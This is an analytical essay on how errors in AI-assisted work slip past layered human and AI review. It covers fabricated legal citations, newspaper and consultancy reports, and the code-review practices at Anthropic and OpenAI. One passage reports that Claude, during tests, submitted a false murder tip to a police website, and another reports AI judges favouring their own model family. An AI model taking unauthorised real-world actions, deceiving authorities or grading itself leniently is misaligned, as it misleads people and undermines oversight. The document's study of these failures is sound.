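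The experiments also differed in workload. Loafing was clearest when participants had two other jobs to do, and weak or absent when they had only one. Most office reviewers resemble the first group, since they fit reviewing around their own work. However, earlier research found that people loaf less on difficult tasks, because they think their contribution is needed. The experiments differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell from them how much of the loafing was due to workload.

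People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they work alone. In Cymek's mammogram experiments, only 10% of the images contained a target, and individuals found about 40% of the targets. As AI systems improve, serious errors in their drafts will become rarer, and that alone may make the remaining ones harder to spot.

The most important difference between the experiments and office review may be that experimenters told every participant exactly what to check. Even participants who loafed checked dozens of diagnoses or searched most of each image. In an office, a reviewer can decide that the citations are not their concern and never open one. The experiments measured how much effort falls when everyone knows the task, so they provide little evidence of how often nobody checks an entire aspect of the work, such as its citations.

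### When relying on an earlier check is sensible

A reviewer is often right to skip a check that someone competent has just made. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, checked less when they thought checking was worth less, and repeated success made it seem less valuable. Some deliberately checked less to save time. Others didn't notice that they had stopped paying attention, including one who started checking again only after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

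Whether to repeat a check depends on how likely it is that somebody has already made it. Suppose one report in ten contains a serious false citation. Checking the citations takes 80 minutes and finds such an error 80% of the time, and correcting one after publication takes 40 hours. If two reviewers' misses are unrelated, the average time that a further check saves is as follows:

| Chance that someone has already checked | Chance that an error remains | Average time saved by checking |
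|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 38 minutes |
| 50% | 6% | 115 minutes |
| 0% | 10% | 192 minutes |

With these numbers, a reviewer should skip the 80-minute check only if they are at least 73% sure that somebody has already done it. If an error took 400 hours to fix, the check would be worth repeating even if the reviewer were certain it had been done. The partner in the warehouse example probably felt more than 73% sure that the colleague had opened the citations. That estimate was the mistake, because the partner's only evidence was the colleague's competence. In the Resume Now survey, only 40% of workers said they review AI output every time, so a reviewer who knows nothing else about a document should not feel 73% sure that it has been checked.

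Reviewers' growing trust in AI agents is harder to judge. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub during 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

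Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had learned that the code was good would still have inspected it as closely. But the agents received updates during the period, and better code gives even a careful reviewer less to comment on. The changes stayed about the same size. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects also fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Approval tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is some evidence against the updates as the explanation. Still, reviewers may have learned which tasks to give the agents. Without knowing how many faults the code contained, nobody can tell whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

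Colleagues can rely on a review more safely when the reviewer says what they did. Some of the developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* add a note to AI-assisted reviews to confirm that they personally reviewed the code. The note is better evidence of checking than neat presentation, though it doesn't show which properties they examined. Other developers avoid running an AI reviewer on a colleague's change, and one of them asked who would then have to work out whether its comments are right. If the author of the change and the reviewer each expect the other to do this, each will believe that the other has checked the AI system's findings.

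## Published errors that passed through several hands

Two American law firms made this kind of mistake in April 2025 and then had to explain it under oath. Court papers, official letters and government records show how their error, and several others, passed from one person to the next. In some cases people assumed somebody else had checked. In others they skipped the usual review, or did it and missed the errors.

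### Checks that everyone assumed

The two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented a woman suing the insurer State Farm. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, to settle a dispute over which documents the insurer could withhold, and he asked both sides for a short brief. Wilner's order, filed at the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), includes sworn statements from three of the lawyers about what they did and assumed.

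| Person | What they did | What they believed about the citations |
|---|---|---|
| Senior partner, Ellis George | Researched an outline with three AI tools and emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI | The notes were accurate, and someone would check the citations before filing |
| Associate, K&L Gates | Turned the outline into a brief and added more cases | Someone had already checked the outline's cases |
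| Partner, K&L Gates | Made high-level comments on the draft | The outline was reliable, and Ellis George would check the citations before filing |

Ellis George then filed the ten-page brief. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited cases did not exist, and some quotations from real cases were invented.

The associate had verified the cases they found themselves but not the ones from the outline, and a reader of the brief could not tell which cases had been checked. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and knew its standards, and the K&L Gates partner had worked with the outline's author for years. Both had good reason to trust a colleague's legal judgement, but no evidence that anyone had opened the outline's cases.

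K&L Gates blocked specialist AI research tools for staff who had not completed its training, and neither of its lawyers on the brief had access to them. This safeguard did not help because it covered only the firm's own use of AI, and the invented cases arrived by email from another firm. The lawyer who wrote the outline had read the California State Bar's guidance on AI and knew about the risk, but was preparing for a trial due to start on the day of the brief's deadline.

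Wilner found the brief persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked up some of the cases. Checking all 27 citations would have taken less than an hour at two minutes each, the rate assumed earlier for the warehouse report, though legal cases may take longer. The firms had to pay $31,100, mostly to cover the cost of Wilner's time. Wilner also threw out their briefs and refused the requests they had made about the documents. Their client paid none of the money but still lost the motion.

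"Heat Index", a summer guide published as a newspaper supplement the following month, passed through a similar chain. The *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* both distributed it. Ten of the 15 books on its recommended reading list did not exist, according to an apology by the *Sun-Times*' chief executive that Logan reposted on a writers' forum. Tribune Chronicle's *Fictional fiction* (2025) reported that the freelance writer had used AI and not checked the results. According to comments quoted in PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert*, the writer usually did check but "totally missed it" this time.

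The writer worked for King Features, a company that supplies articles to many newspapers. FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list* quotes King Features as saying it has a strict policy against using AI to create content. Nobody at the *Sun-Times*' owner had reviewed this supplement or earlier ones from King Features, a spokesman said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. He explained that the supplements came from a newspaper publisher, a remark also quoted in Willison's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*. According to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025), the cover carried the *Sun-Times*' name and did not mention King Features. Readers could therefore assume that the supplement was the newspaper's own.

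Newspapers can reasonably rely on a supplier's checks, but the *Sun-Times* needed some evidence that the supplier had made them. A ban on AI is not evidence of that, because a writer can break the ban, as this one did, or invent a book without AI. The law firms made their assumptions about a single document, whereas the *Sun-Times* had made the same assumption about every supplement it bought from King Features.

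### Reviews that courts skipped

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued rulings with errors from AI-assisted drafts. Judge Julien Neals (2025) of New Jersey and Judge Henry Wingate (2025) of Mississippi explained the errors in letters answering questions from Senator Charles Grassley. Both judges normally put every draft through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but in each case an early draft went onto the public court record without that review.

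In New Jersey, a law-school intern working for Judge Neals used ChatGPT to research a case about a company's statements to investors. Neals prohibited this but had told staff so only verbally, and the intern's law school also prohibited it. The ruling appeared on 30 June. On 22 July, defence lawyers wrote to point out its errors, which included two quotations wrongly attributed to the defendants, according to a letter from Senator Grassley.

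In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order in a civil rights case. State lawyers noticed that the order named the wrong parties and referred to allegations that were not in the original complaint, PYMNTS reported. Judge Wingate replaced the order after three days.

These cases differ from the law firms' brief because each court had a review process that the draft never went through, so they don't show whether that process would have caught the errors. Neither judge explained who had put the draft on the record or whether the judge had read it first. Several levels of review offer little protection if someone can bypass them all by uploading the wrong file.

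Lawyers who read the rulings could not have known this. A published ruling carries a judge's authority, so it appears to have passed every review. The lawyers in both cases knew the facts well enough to spot the errors, but someone relying on either ruling in a later case might not have noticed them.

### Reviews that missed the errors

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system it uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. Deloitte's 237-page final report, published in the summer of 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judge.

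The department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. According to a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte's team also used AI near the end of the project for two jobs that it regarded as publishing tasks: to shorten a summary of a court case, and to "complete and format" the report's citations in line with a style guide. Completing a citation is riskier than formatting it, because the AI system has to supply missing details and can invent a title or page number instead of finding the real one.

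In September Deloitte told the finance department that staff had reviewed the AI output before using it, and had corrected some errors but missed others. In October its chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts could be true if someone read the output but the team skipped steps the firm's rules required. Deloitte did not disclose how many of the sources anyone had opened.

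The client had also looked at the footnotes. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems three days before the final report was due. Nine were broken web links and three involved page numbers. The invented works discovered later had no links, so checking links could not have exposed them, even if they were already in the draft.

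Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, had told journalists the report was "full of fabricated references". A journalist then emailed the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about four works. The department (2025) released the email with its later letters to Deloitte. The supposed author of two of the works had confirmed that they did not exist. Another was a real article cited under the wrong title. Deloitte had used it to support a recommendation about designing software in modules, but the journalist said the article argued against placing excessive conditions on welfare, a mismatch that correcting the title would not fix.

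Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed its client, the employment department, of the cause of the errors. The employment department disputed this, saying that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to AI. If the department is right, it had less reason than it should have had to suspect the rest of the report. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587 at the department's request. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a party press release about a Senate hearing, gives the contract total as A$440,000, which makes the refund about 22%.

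On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion containing invented material in bankruptcy proceedings involving a company called Prince Global Holdings. Boies Schiller Flexner, another law firm in the case, pointed out errors about a week later. In a letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explained that its written rules require lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI and to independently check everything it produces. Whoever prepared the motion had not followed those rules, and the errors then got through the firm's separate process for reviewing citations.

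PYMNTS calls this a "secondary review". The firm did not say who did it or how, so it is unclear whether the reviewer opened the cited cases or only checked the form of the citations. The corrections suggest that the review was shallow. The firm listed corrections to 21 passages in the motion, including a case cited with the wrong volume, page and year. It also listed corrections to 21 passages in other documents from the same proceedings, and did not believe that AI had caused any of those errors. Many were minor, such as a wrong paragraph number, but a reviewer who opened each source and turned to the cited passage would have caught many of them, whether a person or an AI system had made them.

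Large accounting firms also withdrew or corrected reports in 2026. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-generated material, examined a KPMG report and found that only 5 of its 45 citations were accurate. Reports by PwC Middle East were affected too. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but anyone can check its count by looking up the 45 sources. The firms said they had quality controls. Such general statements are harder to check, and they don't show whether reviewers skipped the citations, checked them superficially or assumed the authors had checked them.

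### Corrections that missed further errors

People who learn of one error often correct it and leave others in place. Wilner emailed the two law firms to ask about two citations. Within about two hours, they filed a new version of the brief without the faulty material he had identified, but it still contained about half a dozen AI errors. The K&L Gates partner had been confident that the problem was mostly limited to those two citations. The associate told Wilner that the firms had "addressed and updated" the citations. Wilner thought that refiling the brief without disclosing the use of AI was perhaps the worst part of the episode.

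The partner treated Wilner's email as a complete list of errors, but Wilner had looked up only some of the cases. If he had opened six of the 27 citations at random and found two bad ones, the natural estimate would have been that a third of all 27, or nine, were bad, which is about the actual number. He did not choose at random, and the order doesn't give the number he opened, but two invented or misquoted cases should have been enough to prompt a full check.

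Wilner then ordered one of the senior lawyers to check every citation. Three lawyers eventually each did so, although nobody had checked them all before filing. Their lists of errors were nearly identical, partly because they had compared findings. All three placed one passage on page 477 of a decision, but Wilner had found it on page 483. The lawyers' agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because their checks were not independent.

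Deloitte's corrections took longer. The firm first assured the department that the errors were limited to citations and references. Five days after the first enquiry, the journalist sent a second, pointing out the invented quotation from the judge and a case number that belonged to an unrelated migration case. The department also began checking the references itself, one by one. Of the first 45 entries in its spreadsheet, it marked 13 for review. It couldn't find four of those sources, and most of the other nine had a wrong date, name or section number. It marked the remaining 32 entries as accurate, including unpublished interview records, but the spreadsheet doesn't record whether anyone had opened those records.

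Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed what the firm called an independent review of the whole report. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that staff did the work on citations by hand, without AI. The department published the corrected report in October 2025 but replaced it in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to the page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The page doesn't describe those corrections, so they may have been trivial. Still, the review had apparently left something to correct, even though the report was already known to contain errors and Deloitte's reputation depended on getting it right.

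Sullivan & Cromwell responded more broadly by re-examining every document it had filed in the proceedings and found the 21 passages that nobody had complained about.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What went wrong | What nobody checked properly | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief by two law firms | Assumed check | Whether the outline's cases and quotations were real | Wilner, who received the brief |
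| *Sun-Times* book list | Assumed check | Whether the books existed | Readers |
| Neals ruling | Skipped review | Quotations | Defence lawyers |
| Wingate order | Skipped review | Parties and allegations | State lawyers |
| Deloitte report | Shallow review, with required steps left out | Whether sources existed and supported the text | An academic |
| Sullivan & Cromwell motion | AI rules ignored, then a review that missed the errors | Citations and quotations | Another law firm in the case |
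| KPMG report | Unclear | Citations | GPTZero |

These failures need different remedies. When people assume that a colleague has checked the work, they need a record of what their colleagues have done. A record would help less at a court that releases the wrong draft, because the staff may already know that nobody has reviewed it. That court needs a way to stop unreviewed drafts from being released. Neither remedy would have helped much at Sullivan & Cromwell if its reviewer truthfully recorded a citation review but never opened the cases. In that case, the firm needed a deeper review, or at least a rule about what a citation review involves.

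Another general reader would probably not have helped much in most of these cases. Partners at both firms had already commented on the brief, and an official had already gone through the footnotes of the Deloitte report. These reviewers were competent and spent time on the documents, but they looked at the argument or the formatting. Usually, nobody opened the source and compared it with the text.

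The table also simplifies some of the cases. At Deloitte, staff apparently reviewed some output and skipped other steps. The *Sun-Times* assumed that its supplier had checked the list, but it had also chosen not to review the supplement itself. The sorting relies on the organisations' own explanations, which they wrote while facing sanctions, lost fees or bad publicity. An organisation may prefer to say that staff broke a good rule rather than admit that the rule was inadequate. The law firms' accounts are more reliable than most, because three people gave them under oath and the accounts agree on the main events.

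### Which errors become public

These cases became public because somebody outside the organisation caught the errors. If a colleague finds an invented citation before publication, the author deletes it and there is usually no public record. A collection of cases like these therefore leaves out errors that internal review caught, as well as errors that nobody has noticed.

As a result, a failure rate can't be calculated from these cases. Suppose ten flawed reports become public in a year. Outsiders might have caught half of 20 flawed reports, or 1% of 1,000. The total number of AI-assisted reports is also unknown. Ten known failures would be one in 1,000 if there were 10,000 reports, but one in a million if there were ten million. Counting more scandals doesn't solve this, because the count also rises when journalists and opposing lawyers look harder.

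The people who found these errors were unusually well placed to do so. Opposing lawyers are paid to look for weaknesses, and a judge can check a case within minutes. The welfare researcher who examined the Deloitte report knew the field. An internal report on closing two warehouses has no such readers. Most respondents to the Macabacus survey believed an AI error had got through in the past year, but few of those errors are likely to have made the news.

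Invented sources are probably also overrepresented in public cases. Anyone can show conclusively that a book does not exist, but it is much harder to prove that a report misinterpreted a real study or drew the wrong conclusion from correct figures. The journalist's complaint about the Deloitte report's use of a real article received less attention than the imaginary books, though a misused source can do just as much damage to a recommendation.

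The cases also cannot show that AI has made published errors more common. Sullivan & Cromwell's corrections included many mistakes that it believed people had made without AI. To compare error rates, the same person would need to check every citation in a sample of documents from before and after a firm adopted AI.

### What the organisations changed

Neals put the ban on AI research and drafting in writing and strengthened the review of draft opinions. A written rule is harder to misunderstand than a verbal one, but the intern had also broken a strict law school policy, and Sullivan & Cromwell had written rules, compulsory training and a system for tracking who had completed it. King Features fired the writer of the book list, which removed one person who had failed to check but did not by itself ensure that an editor would check later articles.

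Deloitte added a description of AI use to the corrected report's methodology. According to its list of changes, this description covered the code analysis tool that the department had agreed to. The list did not mention disclosing the use of AI to complete citations or shorten the court summary, the tasks that had caused the known errors. A reader of the new description could learn that Deloitte had used AI, but not which parts of the report most needed checking.

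Wingate made the most specific change. A second law clerk must now independently review every draft before it reaches the judge, and staff must print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. Staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, and if no cases are attached, the next reader can see that the step was skipped. Printing a case doesn't establish that it supports the sentence citing it, but it does give the next reader the text. Printing cases also wouldn't have caught the reported errors in Wingate's own order, which were about the parties and their allegations. To catch those, the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the original complaint.

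## How AI companies divide code review between people and models

Wingate's court added a second person to check each draft. AI companies have mostly added AI reviewers instead, because their models now write code faster than their engineers can read it. Anthropic runs an AI reviewer on nearly every code change and leaves approval to a person. One product team at OpenAI has AI agents review and merge each other's changes, and people review the code only if they choose to. Both companies sell the reviewers they describe, and neither company's account includes the number of bugs that remain after review.

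### An AI reviewer and a human approver at Anthropic

Anthropic released its AI reviewer to customers on 9 March 2026, after months of internal use. By then its engineers were each producing about three times as much code as a year earlier, and review had become a bottleneck, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). The company's Anthropic documentation describes how a change passes through the system:

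1. An engineer opens a pull request.
2. Several AI agents read the change and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different kind of fault, such as a logic error or a security hole.
3. A verification step compares each suspected fault with what the code actually does and discards false alarms.
4. The system removes repeats, ranks the remaining faults by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines.
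5. A person decides whether to approve the change.

An AI review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. The AI reviewer can neither approve a change nor block one. If it crashes, runs out of time or reaches the customer's spending limit, the change can still go ahead. The page shows a notice of the failure, but the approver has to read it. Someone who sees no comments and concludes that the code is clean may be relying on a check that was never completed. Unless the team tells the AI reviewer to look for missing tests, a person has to do it.

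The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before it introduced an AI reviewer to 54% by March 2026. The AI reviewer found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. It flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login checks for a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem.

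The rise from 16% to 54% means that far more changes now get specific criticism, but it doesn't measure how much of that criticism comes from people, who may comment less when they expect the AI reviewer to do it. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. If they rate findings as customers do, by clicking an optional button, that figure excludes any wrong findings they ignored.

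In *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026, Anthropic reported that it ran its AI reviewer over old code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Those bugs had got past whatever checks existed at the time, so the result estimates what AI review would have added to those checks. Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raised in the test. It attributed the faulty code to its engineers, so the result may not carry over to code written by Claude, which by May 2026 made up more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged.

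AI review has not removed the shortage of human reviewers. In the same account, Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck and expects that people will eventually stop writing code and only review it.

### Optional human review on an OpenAI team

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that began building a software product in late August 2025, with all the code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By February 2026 the team had merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the product had grown to around a million lines. The team started with three engineers and later had seven.

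An engineer describes a task in a prompt, and Codex writes the code. Codex then reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until every agent reviewer approves it. Agents often merge the change themselves, and are meant to ask a person only when a decision needs human judgement. Engineers still choose the work, turn users' feedback into requirements and check the results, even when nobody reads the code.

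The team Lopopolo describes merged an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. A million lines of code across 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. At that rate, the team added more than 2,300 lines per engineer per day, which is too much to read closely alongside other work. The figures are good evidence of speed, but Lopopolo gives no error rate.

OpenAI's later advice to customers is more cautious. In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, Srikanth (2026) reported in July that the company's weekly pull requests had more than doubled since the last quarter of 2025. But Srikanth calls the AI system "still an additional reviewer" and leaves enforcement to tests, merge restrictions and required approvals. Companies that buy OpenAI's reviewer should therefore treat Lopopolo's arrangement as one team's experiment, not as the standard way to use the reviewer.

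After engineers at the software company Assembled adopted coding agents, the wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16, as Wang (2026) reports in *Code review bottlenecks*. Assembled then built an AI reviewer that approves low-risk changes itself.

Google has published less about how its engineers review AI-generated code than about how much of it they approve. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). The share was 25% in 2024 (Semafor, 2026, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*). Engineers can approve code without reviewing it, so his statement doesn't establish how much of the code anyone examined. By October Pichai thought the percentage was no longer relevant, and Google was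 tracking productivity and quality instead (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). Quality figures would be better evidence about review, especially if they included faults that engineers found after approval.

### When it is cheaper to correct errors later

Lopopolo defends the OpenAI team's light checks by arguing that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". An agent can fix a fault within minutes, whereas a change waiting for a reviewer delays any work that depends on it.

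The argument is sound for some errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose that human review adds two hours of delay and reading time to each change, one change in ten contains an error, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. Reviewing 100 changes then takes 200 hours and stops six errors, which is worthwhile only if each of those errors would have taken more than about 33 hours to fix later. A leak of customers' data would take longer than that to put right, but a misplaced button would not.

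The product was an internal test version used by hundreds of OpenAI staff and some outside testers. Automated rules restricted which parts of the code could depend on which others, and enforced requirements for naming, file size and reliability. Lopopolo says that merging with so few checks would be irresponsible for a team with low output, and warns that the approach may not work elsewhere without a similar investment in rules and tools.

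Even under these conditions, corrections sometimes took a lot of time. Codex copied patterns that were already in the code, including poor ones, and engineers at first spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up. The team later wrote its standards into the repository and set agents to look for violations, and people can review most of the resulting repairs in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't yet know whether the design of such a product will stay coherent over several years.

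The case for correcting errors later fails when a single error does serious damage or goes unnoticed. Users will complain if a page crashes, but a program that slightly underestimates every delivery cost could run for months while managers base decisions on it. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests, including submitting a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The tip was dated 18 July, but Anthropic discovered it only on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic AI poses as witness, submits fabricated murder tip to police*.

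Some errors can't be undone. A team can restore yesterday's version of a program, but not a customer's deleted records if there is no backup. Replacing a document can also come too late, as it did for the two law firms that lost their motion.

### Why OpenAI prefers fewer, more reliable comments

An AI reviewer can flag every possible fault or only the most likely ones. Precision is the share of its comments that identify real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that it identifies. If a change contains ten faults and the reviewer leaves eight comments, six of them correct, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. A reviewer that flags only the most likely faults might leave four comments, all correct, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%.

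OpenAI chose to give up some recall for higher precision in its AI code reviewer, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). They reasoned that developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that AI reviewers tend to criticise correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse.

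Trębacz and colleagues express the value of showing a developer a possible bug as

*P* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) × *F*

where *P* is the chance that the finding is correct, *S* is the cost it saves if so, *V* is the cost of having a person verify it, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. The reviewer should show a finding when the result is above zero. If verifying takes 10 minutes and a false alarm costs a further 20, both invented figures, the reviewer needs to be this sure:

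| Saving if the finding is correct | Minimum chance that it is correct |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 38% |
| 40 hours | 1% |

How sure a reviewer should be before reporting a problem depends on the code and on how serious the problem would be. Even a faint suspicion that a change will corrupt a payments database is worth mentioning, while a doubtful spelling mistake in someone's private notes is not. OpenAI lets teams adjust this threshold with written instructions. Anthropic's tool has an effort setting, and at the lowest level it reports only its highest-confidence findings.

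Precision and recall can improve together. When OpenAI's researchers let the AI reviewer read the whole codebase and run programs, instead of showing it only the changed lines, it found more serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

When a model reviewer has high precision, its comments are worth reading, but it can still miss many bugs. Suppose 20 of 100 changes contain a serious bug, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. If its recall is 40%, it flags eight changes and passes 92, of which 12 still contain a serious bug. An approver who treats a pass as proof that the code is safe will therefore be wrong about 13% of the time. If recall is 80%, the reviewer passes 84 changes, and the approver's error rate falls to about 5%. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk for this reason, and describe the reviewer as one layer of defence.

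OpenAI's developers seem to take the comments seriously, as they changed their code in response to 52.7% of them. OpenAI also says that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, but gives no figures.

### Merge rates after human and AI review

Independent researchers have found AI comments much less useful in public projects. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from AI reviewers. The paper's own study covers 3,109 pull requests from a public dataset of AI-written changes. Its main comparison uses fewer than half of these, because it includes only requests where the reviewers were all people or all automated, and where they left comments without formally approving the change or asking for revisions.

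| | Automated reviewers only | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 281 | 1,176 |
| Merged | 45% | 68% |
| Closed without merging | 35% | 22% |
| Still open | 20% | 10% |
| Merged, excluding those still open | 56% | 76% |

In the last row, calculated from the study's counts, the gap is about 20 percentage points rather than 23. Requests with both human and AI reviewers fell in between, with 61% to 68% merged. Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that AI reviewers can't effectively replace human ones.

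The merge rate is a weak measure of review quality, since part of a reviewer's job is to stop bad changes. Suppose 30 of 100 changes contain serious faults. A reviewer who approves everything has a merge rate of 100%, while one who stops only the 30 faulty changes has a rate of 70%.

The two groups probably also differed before anyone reviewed them. An automated reviewer can comment on every request within minutes, including ones that no maintainer wants. A person who comments has usually already decided that the change might be worth having. In many projects, a request with only automated comments may be one that people ignored, which would also explain why twice as large a share of them were still open. Chowdhury and Ferdous note that their result is a correlation.

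The researchers suggest that noisy comments contributed to the failures. Of the 98 requests closed after automated review alone, 60% had mostly noisy comments, meaning that fewer than about a third of the comments raised an important problem. But the researchers did not measure noise in the 127 requests that were merged after the same kind of review. If those comments were just as noisy, noise can't explain why some requests failed. The researchers also used keywords to find important comments, so they could have missed useful ones that used different words.

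The study's "code review agents" include security scanners as well as general AI reviewers. GitHub's security tool alone had commented on 36 of the 98 closed requests. A scanner looks for known weaknesses, so it shouldn't be judged as a replacement for a colleague who reads the whole change. The study therefore supports the claim that public projects rarely merge changes without some human interest more strongly than the claim that AI reviewers miss more bugs than people do.

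### Whether an AI reviewer is an independent check

At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code in separate roles, and at Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and also reviews it. A reviewer that starts in a fresh session doesn't see the author's reasoning, but it may still miss the same errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on AI systems to review AI-written code. It cites research in which the errors of AI-written tests clustered, while human errors were more varied. It acknowledges that none of the studies it cites directly tested one AI system writing code and another reviewing it with nothing else to check the code against.

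An experiment published in July came closer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model wrote solutions, then reviewed its own and the other's without being able to run them. The reviewer returned either the original or a corrected version as the final program. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests, and how many solutions the reviewer fixed and broke.

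| Author | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

The strength of the reviewer seems to have mattered more than whether it shared blind spots with the model that wrote the code. Claude, the better programmer of the two, was the better reviewer of both its own solutions and GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 also fixed 21 of its own failures, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes on a second reading. At least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test system from reading the program.

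The 13 solutions that GPT-5.5 broke show the damage a reviewer can do by editing, which was also a concern in the warehouse example. In the cases Xiang and colleagues read, harmful reviews tended to replace a working solution with a new one, while helpful reviews repaired a small part. By default, Anthropic's reviewer only comments, so it avoids this risk.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether different models find different errors. The models reviewed 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

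Part of that gain probably came from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the mixed pair found 57% and the GPT-5.4 pair 52%, a difference that could be due to chance. On a score that combines precision and recall, Claude did best on the code and GPT-5.4 on the tutorials.

Different models still missed many of the same errors. Claude's review found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. Together they found 56.7%, but would be expected to find about 64% if their misses were unrelated. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 on the scale used earlier for human reviewers, some of which may arise because certain errors are hard for any reviewer to spot. When the same model reviewed twice, both reviews found 52% of the errors that either found, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4.

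The experiment has several limitations. An automated program matched comments to errors partly by comparing their words with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, which may have lowered Claude's score. The number of errors Claude found also ranged from 29 to 56 across three runs. More fundamentally, Claude planted the errors on purpose, according to the experiment's logs. A model can recognise a mistake it inserts deliberately, unlike one it makes because it has misunderstood something. The experiment therefore can't measure the most worrying shared errors, which come from misunderstanding.

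OpenAI's data from real work suggest that its AI reviewer has a modest problem with code written by its own model. The reviewer found a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code, and the gap widened when it had less time for reasoning. Developers acted on 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar and see no sign that the reviewer has become much less effective on its own model's code. But the test for known bugs included only those that people had already identified, so it leaves out any that both people and the model missed.

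AI models may also overrate their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most AI judges gave undeserved credit to models from their own family, most severely on a coding benchmark. The effect was small for many of the judges, and two Llama judges graded models from their own family more harshly on answers about health.

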